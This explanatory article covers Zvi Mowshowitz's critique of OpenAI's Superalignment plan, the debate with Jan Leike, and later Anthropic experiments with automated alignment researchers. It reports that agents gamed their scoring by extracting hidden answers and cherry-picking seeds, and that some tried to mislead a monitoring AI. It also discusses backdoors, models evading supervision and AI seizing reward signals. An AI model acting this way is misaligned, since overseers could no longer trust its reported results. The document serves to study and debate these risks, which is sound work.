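# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan

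## What did OpenAI propose, and what did Mowshowitz think it got right?

Superalignment was a research programme at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from July 2023 to May 2024. It aimed to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what its designers intend. The "super" comes from superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. OpenAI deliberately chose this as a harder target than artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks.

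Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional Magic: The Gathering player and founder of several companies, writes long commentaries on AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Within days of the launch, he went through OpenAI's text passage by passage in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023). He applauded most of it but said he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of its central plan.

### The announcement of 5 July 2023

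Mowshowitz was responding to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a short text by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, were to co-lead the new team.

Sutskever and Leike started from a weakness in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. A person who can easily judge a summary of a news article can't judge a million lines of unfamiliar code, and a model trained on that person's ratings may just learn to write code that looks right. They concluded that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". In a footnote, they added that good behaviour in training might not carry over to real use, and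 that models might learn to detect and undermine their supervision.

OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does most or all of the work of a human one. It would then run the system on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems step by step. Mowshowitz's first response was "Oh no", because he thought such a system would itself be an AGI. Leike replied in the comments on the post that the team would not teach AI to do research. He wrote that others would do that anyway, and that the team's job was to make the first system capable of research aligned enough to trust.

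The announcement set a deadline and a standard for success, and people often misstate both. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". The automated researcher was the first step towards that, so it had to exist and be useful well before the deadline. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, got this wrong when he paraphrased the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". OpenAI's standard for "solve" was also demanding, since the team would need evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

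The other is the compute. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the team came "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and Nat McAleese, a member of the team, said much the same on Twitter. OpenAI actually pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That is a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it doesn't grow as the company grows. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute pledges 20 of them, then doubles its total every year. After three years it has 800 units, and the pledged 20 are 2.5% of the total.

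### The three parts of the plan

To align the first automated researcher, OpenAI proposed a training method, a way of checking the result, and a test of the whole procedure.

The training method had to work on tasks that people can't judge alone. Part of it was scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI work. For example, a programmer who couldn't review a model's huge program unaided might manage if a second model listed suspected bugs to check. Some tasks will stay out of reach even with that help, so the team also wanted to study generalization, meaning how a model trained under supervision behaves where nobody can supervise it. One such question is whether a model rewarded for honest answers to questions people can check also answers honestly when they can't.

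Validation came next, and it also covered both behaviour and internals. For behaviour, the team would automate the search for failures. One AI might write many thousands of prompts to coax another into lying or helping with a crime, and flag the ones that worked. For internals, the team would automate interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. A program might look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model states something it has elsewhere treated as false, so the model could fail the check even if its answer was polite and plausible.

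The last part of the plan was adversarial testing, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them. For example, a researcher could train a model to insert a security hole into code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, then give the model to colleagues who don't know the phrase. If they judge it safe, the team learns that its methods failed. Mowshowitz thought this was a great idea for existing, harmless systems but doubted that it would carry over to dangerous ones.

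### What Mowshowitz praised

Mowshowitz gave the opening an "A+". Companies usually hedge about the limits of their own methods, but OpenAI said flatly that its methods would fail and that it had no replacement. He stressed the certainty of the wording: "Not 'may' not scale. Will not scale." He would also have changed "could" to "will" in the footnote. He noticed that OpenAI had called it necessary for superintelligent systems to follow human intent but had not claimed this would be enough, and he thought it wouldn't be.

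Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI was committing a fifth of the compute it had secured to date, not a fifth of its future compute, but he still called this "an amazingly high level of compute, far in excess of anyone's expectations". Leike said it was the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. Mowshowitz didn't object to the four-year target either, reasoning that if the work took six years, the ambitious target might have kept it from taking seven.

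People disagreed about whether the compute commitment proved anything about OpenAI's motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that it was weak evidence because a company that wants to sell AI products needs to steer them better anyway. He offered to bet that the team's work would look economically useful almost immediately. Leike answered that some of it would, such as scalable oversight, but that most of it, such as interpretability and generalization, probably wouldn't. Mowshowitz liked the answer but was still worried. He thought outsiders could take the commitment as strong evidence of good intent if OpenAI actually used the compute for aligning superintelligence.

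Mowshowitz valued OpenAI's readiness to change course more than any detail of the plan. He expected the first plan to fail, but the announcement said that research priorities would "evolve substantially", and he thought a team that noticed failure and changed direction could still succeed. He would have liked the plan to say what OpenAI would do if the four years passed without a solution. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller demanded a binding promise to abandon work on more capable AI in that case. Mowshowitz would have welcomed one, though he thought the team's existence already implied it. He also worried that a formal promise would give OpenAI a strong motive to decide that its alignment team had succeeded.

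OpenAI also promised to share the results and to help make other companies' models safe. Mowshowitz took this as a strong sign that the aim was to keep AI from killing everyone rather than to gain a commercial advantage. He added that if he was wrong about the aim, publishing the results could speed up AI development generally.

He also approved of how OpenAI separated the new team from its existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and other present harms. Mowshowitz saw no conflict between the two kinds of work, though critics of long-term safety research often call it a distraction from present harms. He expected companies to spend heavily on everyday harms out of self-interest. If he was right, long-term research is what needs protecting, because customers aren't asking for it.

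### Should anyone have joined?

Mowshowitz advised people considering a job on OpenAI's new team to look first at the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, a £100 million effort that badly needed experienced people. He thought the OpenAI team was an excellent way for engineers already making OpenAI-style systems more capable to switch to alignment without losing pay or resources. People with other offers of alignment work had a harder choice. He thought they had more reason to join if they trusted themselves to improve the culture around them and stand firm under pressure, and less if they were able to lead a project of their own. Anyone who joined should be ready "at any time to take a stand and if necessary quit".

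The advice emphasized character so heavily because, as far as Mowshowitz could tell, one of OpenAI's biggest failures was that it had not built a culture of safety. He hoped the new team might start one, and said that if he were hiring for it, he would look for people who fully accepted how hard and dangerous the problem was. He also rejected OpenAI's statement that alignment is "fundamentally a machine learning problem", arguing that the work needs many other skills. Leike conceded in his reply that the wording had been too strong.

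### What became of the pledge

The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. He formally left in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, confirmed in *Openness on OpenAI* that it was being merged into other teams.

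Leike gave his reasons on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and he thought far more of its effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models. His team had at times been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which related directly to Mowshowitz's complaint of the year before.

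A few days later, Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses each quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. According to one source, nobody had ever defined the pledge. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

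These sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. They all agreed on the main point but disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman, while another said it had affected the team from the start. Leike had also complained about compute, under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

It is hard to reconcile OpenAI's compute pledge with its decisions to turn down the team's requests for chips and then close the team in the first year. OpenAI could argue that, read strictly, it had pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and called the team its "chief basic research bet", so work by other teams might count towards the total. It also had more than three of the four years left to meet the pledge.

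Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in a joint note. Axios (2024), in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, treated it as a public recommitment to safety. They wrote that OpenAI would keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", continue safety research on several timescales, and might delay releases that fell short of its safety bar. They did not mention the 20%. Mowshowitz (2024) printed the full note in *OpenAI: Exodus* and found nothing new in it.

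John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated team, and OpenAI has reorganised several times since. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as it merged safety and research under a new vice president. The next month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also disbanded the group that assesses catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains.

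Mowshowitz wrote "Bravo" about the pledge in 2023 but later revised his view. In *OpenAI: Exodus* he called the failure to honour it "a very bad sign" and listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI or been fired within six months. By 2026 his view had hardened further. In *OpenAI #16* he put the episode under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake" and accused OpenAI of trying to make people forget a promise that had been "massively broken".

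Unlike some other doubters of the team's methods, Mowshowitz did not welcome its end. They assumed that OpenAI would move the resources to better long-term safety research, but he saw no sign of that. In May 2024, he still thought the approach would fail on very advanced systems, but he expected one of the team's main ideas, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, to be "highly useful" for GPT-5. He therefore saw closing the team as bad business as well as bad safety policy.

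## Would a human-level AI researcher make the hard problem easier?

OpenAI planned a handover: people would align a human-level AI, which would then do most of the work of aligning superintelligence. For Mowshowitz, the hard problem was how a less intelligent system could align a more intelligent one. He doubted that the handover made this any easier, for four reasons:

1. An AI that can do an alignment researcher's job is in effect an AGI, so the first step already needs an aligned AGI.
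2. "Human level" is a narrow target, and may not exist at all, because AI skills are so uneven.
3. If people align one AI, which aligns a stronger one, which aligns a stronger one still, flaws build up along the chain.
4. Alignment lost at one stage doesn't come back later.

Leike answered all four in his comment on the essay. Mowshowitz called it the best comment his blog had ever had. Two weeks after the launch, he went through it line by line in *AI #21* (2023), one of his weekly news roundups.

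### Does the first step need an aligned AGI?

Mowshowitz argued that alignment draws on general skills and knowledge, so it cannot be a narrow, safe specialty. A system that could do it as well as a human researcher could do many other things, including research on making AI more capable. He admitted that this depended on how one defines AGI and a human-level researcher. But if he was right, OpenAI would run into some of the problems of superintelligence before it had any automated help with them. The first system might, for example, recognize tests and behave differently during them.

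Leike agreed that someone would have to align this first system, but he thought that would be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. He also argued that it was the only job people needed to do, because an AI as smart as the smartest humans could solve the hard problem if they could, and if they couldn't, no plan run by humans would work.

Mowshowitz argued that "aligned enough" is an unusually high bar for an AI that does alignment research. If a coding assistant is slightly dishonest about whether its programs work, users will hit the bugs. But if an automated alignment researcher is slightly dishonest about whether a safety method works, people may apply the method to a stronger system and discover the flaw too late.

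In an earlier essay, Leike had given an example of a safer kind of help, an engine that takes a formal mathematical statement and produces a proof that a simple program can check. Mowshowitz agreed that this would be useful and could be safe, but asked why OpenAI then described its goal as a human-level researcher. The question is fair, but the example also weakens his own premise, because a company can get a lot of research help from a system that couldn't replace a researcher. The AGI-first objection holds against full replacement, which is what OpenAI announced, but has much less force against automating parts of the job.

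### How wide is the human-level window?

Mowshowitz thought an AI below human level wouldn't be useful enough, and one above it would be too capable for people to align. He thought people might not notice that they had overshot. Leahy, the Conjecture chief executive, said his view of the plan depended on how OpenAI would ensure "it is human level and no more".

Leike thought the window was fairly wide. He wrote that models had been moving slowly through the human range and that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He expected models to stay much better than people at some things, such as translation, and much worse at others, such as arithmetic. He still expected a period when they would be very useful for alignment research, and he thought the team could track their progress and be ready for it.

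Mowshowitz didn't accept the comparison. He considered GPT-4 well below human level overall, and thought it often performed within the human range because it had learned to imitate humans on those tasks. He also saw a problem with bottlenecks. If research consists, for example, of reading papers, writing code, running experiments and judging which results matter, an AI might far outdo people at the first three while still failing at the last, so humans would remain the limit on progress. By the time it matched them at judgement, it would be well above human level overall, and people would already have had to align something smarter than themselves.

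Both of them were partly right. Anthropic's experiments, described below, show that models became useful for alignment research while people still had to supply much of the judgement, as Leike expected. But "human level" seems a poor name for this stage, because the agents in those experiments were far faster than people at one kind of research and unproven at others. Nobody knows whether this stage will last long enough for the hard problem to be solved.

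### The game of telephone

Mowshowitz expected that if A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, alignment would degrade along the chain like a message in a game of telephone. Each aligner would be at a disadvantage against a more capable system, and would pass on its own flaws. He called alignment "inscrutable" and "squishy", and thought people would struggle to measure it even in favourable circumstances. A chain ending in a superintelligence would involve circumstances very unlike any that people had tested.

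A calculation with invented numbers shows how such losses could compound. If each handover preserves 95% of the alignment, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) is left after ten handovers. At 99%, about 90% is left. The calculation assumes that alignment is a single quantity, that every handover loses the same share of it, and that nobody repairs the damage.

The telephone argument depends mostly on its last assumption, Mowshowitz's claim that lost alignment doesn't come back. Suppose instead that people find and restore half of whatever is missing after every handover. The first handover cuts alignment to 95%, and the repair raises it to 97.5%. As the chain gets longer, the level after repairs settles at about 95% rather than continuing to fall.

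Leike objected to describing the plan as a chain in which each AI aligns the next. If AI B invents a new alignment technique and people use it to align AI C, he wrote, then people are still doing the aligning, and B has only given them an idea. He compared the plan to building the first compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Writing a modern compiler directly in machine instructions would be impractical, so programmers write a minimal one that way, then use it to compile a better one written mostly in a more convenient language. This process isn't circular, and each version makes the next one easier to build.

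Mowshowitz liked the compiler analogy but pointed out that programmers have to trust the old compiler. Someone could tamper with it so that it inserts a backdoor into every new compiler it translates, along with instructions for passing the backdoor on. A programmer who read only the new compiler's source code would find nothing wrong. Ordinary bugs can spread the same way.

Mowshowitz called Leike's point about who does the aligning "great", and agreed that the approach might be safe if AI only supplied techniques. But the chain was meant to keep each aligner close in ability to the system it was aligning. If humans align every system themselves, the gap between them and the latest one can grow without limit, and he asked how they would understand what was going on. OpenAI could therefore have a long chain of small steps, in which errors might accumulate, or a short chain with a huge gap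 at the end. Leike's reply answers the telephone argument only as long as people can tell whether a technique from B is any good.

### Can lost alignment come back?

Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI was relying on "good enough" alignment at human level, and that this could only work if people could recover the missing alignment later. Leike gave a simple way to do it. If a model trained with RLHF suggests an improvement to RLHF that makes models invent fewer facts, researchers can go back to the untrained model and train it with the improved method. The new model is better aligned, and only the idea comes from the old one. Leike added that he wasn't claiming RLHF would be enough for the automated researcher.

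Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a broader version of the argument in a comment on LessWrong. He thought people could recover lost alignment as long as they could get useful intellectual work out of a system. He expected a misaligned model to lie only about specific things that people find hard to verify, and a human-level model to have trouble keeping its lies consistent across many copies of itself. Another commenter complained that Mowshowitz had ignored research on value learning, which explores how an AI that starts out roughly aligned might converge on what people really want.

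Mowshowitz conceded some of this. He wrote that an AI's idea for a better technique could go "back up the chain", which would get around the loss of alignment but wouldn't solve the hard steps. So the claim that lost alignment never returns is wrong as a general rule. A narrower version still holds, and Ngo's argument supports it. If models lie mainly where people can't check, the flaws that persist will be those nobody can detect, and a flawed model has no reason to suggest a cure for them.

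Of the four premises, the AGI-first objection holds against OpenAI's stated goal, and the narrow window is valid as a warning about timing. The other two depend on whether people can judge the research that AI produces.

Mowshowitz allowed that the plan might be merely of "game-style impossible-level difficulty" rather than certain to fail, and admitted that he kept having ideas for it and would love to try. OpenAI was working on relatively easy problems in the hope that solving them would help with the hard ones, and he thought this was reasonable if the easy problems were the bottleneck. Solving them might then let researchers try many more solutions to the hard problem, much faster. He called this a plausible hypothesis, and researchers have since begun to test it.

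### Weak models supervising strong ones

Mowshowitz wrote that if he were pursuing a step-by-step plan like OpenAI's, he would start by trying to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. The Superalignment team tried something close to this, and Collin Burns and colleagues published the team's paper on it in December 2023. The team trained a stronger model on the judgements of a weaker one, a method called weak-to-strong supervision. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for a superintelligence.

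They scored the results by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap that weak supervision closes between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best performance. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the teacher's answers, mistakes included, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. If it copied the teacher's mistakes, it would stay at 60%, a PGR of 0.

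Burns and colleagues had a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above the model supervising it. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Mowshowitz welcomed the paper but was underwhelmed. He hoped such concrete work would at least expose the approach's flaws early.

PGR can't show whether the approach would work on a superintelligence. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate PGR, so they choose tasks that people can already grade. It also measures how well the student does a task, not whether the student is trying to do what people want.

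### Nine agents and one score

After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In April 2026 he was one of five researchers who gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, about eight times larger, as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

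Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions without showing it the answers. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the training data, and left the rest to the agents. After five more days, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

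The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Their 800 hours equal twenty 40-hour weeks, and they were free to invent methods while the humans tuned old ones. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, let them practise on the test data. But these advantages don't account for a result so far above the human one at that price.

The agents also gamed the score, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

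- On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which again made the teacher unnecessary.
- Some agents trained a model many times with different random starting numbers, kept the luckiest version and built on it.
- Others extracted the hidden answers. They changed a single prediction, resubmitted the set and checked whether the score went up.

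The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but when they patched the set-up, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether the honest methods worked elsewhere by applying two of the best to new tasks. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

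The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines that with the strong model's own initial opinion, and trains on the corrected labels. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had drawn out the model's opinions poorly rather than hit a fundamental limit. Anthropic described the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues give it a PGR of only 0.78. The trial therefore left open whether the best method would work on a production model.

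The experiment is still decent evidence for the hypothesis that Mowshowitz had allowed. AI agents can now do months of trial and error in days when the results can be scored numerically. Anthropic said it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. Its researchers hope to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge research that can't be scored this way. If that worked, progress on the easy problems would help with the hard ones, but the experiment didn't test it.

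### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Anthropic researchers moved from studying a stand-in for alignment to studying misbehaviour directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covers ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards.

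For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method and submitted its code to a monitoring AI for approval. The agent then had about 30 minutes of training time on one chip. A method's score was based on how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one it closed, averaged over three to five public benchmarks. It got no credit unless all of the benchmarks improved. The researchers rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities, and didn't let agents train the small model on a stronger model's outputs.

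The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), with 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the unmodified model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, against 85% for the agents' best methods over several runs. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Perhaps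 more telling, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

The monitors found less cheating this time, flagging 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation itself.

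The study covers only failures that people have already named and learned to measure, because an agent can't improve a score that doesn't exist. This leaves out failures that are new, rare or hard to recognise. The researchers also didn't check whether the fixes would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

One part of the study comes close to Mowshowitz's suggested first step. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit covering all ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

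A weaker model did improve the alignment of a stronger one, at least on an audit it was trying to score well on. But the capability gap between them was small, 156 versus 158 on a general index, and the early Opus had already had some training on alignment-relevant data. The experiment also tested only one handover. To test the telephone argument, researchers would need to have the newly aligned model align its own successor, repeat this several times, and look for flaws the audit wasn't built to find.

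## Could people tell whether the research, or the system, was sound?

Under OpenAI's plan, people would have to judge both the research an AI gave them and the AI itself. Leike thought they could do both well enough to get started. Mowshowitz expected them to succeed in the easy cases but fail in the dangerous ones.

### Is it easier to judge work than to do it?

Leike had given his reasons seven months before the launch, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One was that evaluation is easier than generation: it takes less skill and effort to tell whether a piece of work is good than to produce it. If this holds for alignment research, people can leave most of the research to AI and spend their own time checking it. He gave five examples:

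- Formal problems: a computer can quickly check a completed sudoku grid, but completing a huge one may take impractically long. Problems with quickly checkable answers form a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that many of them have no quick method of solution.
- Games: football fans can tell who is winning, though few could play at that level.
- Consumer products: comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one.
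- Jobs: companies spend far less effort on judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If this told them nothing, promotions and firings would be random.
- Academic research: a machine learning paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours on it between them.

Leike also named exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and dietary supplements are often poor because buyers can't test them without a laboratory. He admitted that his examples didn't settle the matter for alignment research. But he added that if people couldn't judge such research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others.

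Mowshowitz thought the examples covered mostly easy cases. NP problems come with a precise definition of success, but in chess, judging a position is almost the same skill as playing well, and Magic experts can argue for hours about who is ahead. It may be easier to build Twitter than to work out what it does to society. He also thought the 1,000-hour figure was misleading, because researchers spend most of that time on things like running experiments and writing up. He compared this to painting a house, where the painting takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, but choosing the colour doesn't take 20 hours.

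Leike replied that it can be hard to see who is ahead in chess or Magic, but it is very easy to see who has won. This helps with research that has a clear final result, such as a formal proof that a program can check, but a claim that a superintelligence will be safe gets such a result only after somebody switches the superintelligence on. Even a clear score can mislead, as Anthropic's automated researchers showed when they gamed theirs.

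Mowshowitz's main objection was that the average ease of evaluation is a poor guide to how safe people are from deception. Suppose evaluation is easy in 99% of cases and hard in 1%. An honest researcher's mistakes will be scattered across both, so a checker will catch nearly all of them, but a researcher who wants to fool the checker will put the flaw in the hard 1%.

Leike had already conceded part of this, writing that work designed to mislead might be much harder to evaluate. In his example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. His remedy was to discard any AI-generated research that people couldn't rigorously evaluate. He thought OpenAI could accept the waste, since an automated researcher wouldn't have to compete in the market with less careful products. The remedy is sensible,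 but it only works if people know which research they can't evaluate, and the reviewer in his example would have thought the code was fine.

### The peer-review experiment

Of Leike's five examples, peer review is the closest to the job he had in mind, and its consistency has been measured. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, and found that the committees gave the same verdict on 77% of them. Leike considered this a lot of signal for about a hundredth of the effort. Mowshowitz called it "actually pretty terrible" and said it meant that at least one in eight evaluations was wrong.

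Suppose that every paper has a correct verdict. When two committees disagree, exactly one is wrong, so disagreement on 23% of papers means that at least 11.5% of all verdicts are wrong. The true figure is higher if both committees are sometimes wrong about the same paper. If each errs independently with probability *e*, they disagree when only one errs, so 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.23 and *e* is about 13%. Mowshowitz's figure of one in eight, or 12.5%, is a reasonable estimate, though slightly too high as a minimum.

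Much of the 77% agreement could have arisen by chance. Committees reject most papers, so they would often agree even if they never read any. If each accepted a quarter of papers at random, both would accept 6.25% (0.25²) and both would reject 56.25% (0.75²), so they would agree 62.5% of the time. The real committees accepted 22.7% on average, so they would agree 64.9% of the time by chance. Reading the papers eliminated only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. The 77% also includes 118 papers counted as agreements that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees agreed on 73%.

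Leike also said that committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a "spotlight". This figure seems to come from counting only these top papers as accepted. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common, so nearly all of the agreement was on papers that neither had chosen.

| What counts as accepted | Committees agreed | Expected by chance | Choices the other committee didn't share |
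|---|---|---|---|
| Any accepted paper | 77.0% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Talks and spotlights only | 94.6% | 94.1% | 89% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues put the disagreement over top papers at 5.8%, which would explain Leike's 94%, but their counts give 48 papers out of 882, or 5.4%. Either rate is close to what chance alone would produce. In 26 of the 54 cases where one committee gave a paper a top rating, the other rejected it.

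Still, not every disagreement was a mistake. When the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited a similar experiment from 2014, in which committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from personal opinion. Seven years after the experiment, rejected papers with higher scores tended to have more citations, but accepted papers' scores did not predict their citations. The researchers concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

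This partly supports Leike, because people save a lot of work if a few hours of checking can weed out the worst of an AI's ideas. But his plan also needs people to say with confidence that a particular method is sound, and here the experiment supports Mowshowitz. Some of the disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, because of a "fatal flaw". Committees missed such problems even though most of these authors were presumably not trying to hide anything.

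### Judging the steps or judging the results

Leike had left open how well people could evaluate AI work that was too dangerous to try out. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, discussed this question on LessWrong, in an exchange that Mowshowitz covered at length. Christiano agreed with most of Leike's high-level points but was more worried about letting AI systems act and then judging the results.

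Process-based supervision means judging an AI's proposed steps before it takes them, while outcome-based supervision means judging the results. If an AI's job is to make a company's servers faster, an engineer using process-based supervision reads each proposed change and rejects any that seem unwise or that she can't understand. With outcome-based supervision, the AI makes its changes and the company measures the servers' speed.

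Christiano saw drawbacks both in approving only what overseers understand and in judging an AI by its results. An AI will learn things about the consequences of its actions that its overseers don't know, so if they approve only what they understand, they lose some of its best ideas. This loss is an alignment tax (capability, time or money given up to make a system safer), and it could make a careful company uncompetitive. Judging by results avoids the tax but rewards the AI for whatever produces a good measurement. A capable enough AI might get the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors, the reward signal or the computers it runs on, and overseers might get no warning. He added that a large tax is a bad sign, because it suggests that the model understands things its overseers don't, which makes deception easier.

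He didn't think either problem was severe yet. He found it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before takeover became a significant risk. He expected real systems to use a messy mixture of both kinds of supervision, and he expected developers to adjust the mixture as they learned what worked.

Mowshowitz agreed with Christiano's criticisms of Leike but did not share this relative calm. He found it very hard to see how anyone could get that much research from AI without a substantial risk of takeover, then or later. He also didn't think running an AI's code would reveal much, because a problem could lie dormant or appear only when many copies of the system worked together. He disliked adjusting a messy mixture because it assumes that people get more than one try. But he accepted that people could limit AI to work they can follow, even though this would reduce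 its productivity. Organisations already restrict their most capable people to what their supervisors can follow, and may lose most of those people's potential productivity as a result.

In Anthropic's second experiment with automated researchers, a monitor vetted the agents' plans and benchmarks scored their results. This combination worked well enough for small models and known failures. Christiano's near-term forecast has held up better than Mowshowitz's so far, but they disagreed mainly about more capable systems.

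### Which alignment research can people check?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the question more precise in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research by separating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from what he called conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. The distinction depends on how people evaluate the work, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because astronomers could test its predictions.

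Much alignment research is experimental. If an AI proposes a way to make models less sycophantic, researchers can try it and measure the change. Other research is conceptual, such as working out how a superintelligence might go wrong, or arguing that the evidence as a whole shows a new system is safe to build. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about automating the experimental research, because people have a much better record of evaluating science than of evaluating philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He suggested automating the experimental research first, then using it to develop and test better ways of evaluating the conceptual research.

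This partly reconciles Leike and Mowshowitz. Leike's claim is most convincing for experimental work, but the judgement Mowshowitz cared about most, whether it is safe to go ahead with a superintelligence, is partly conceptual. Nobody can test that judgement by going ahead, because people could die if it were wrong.

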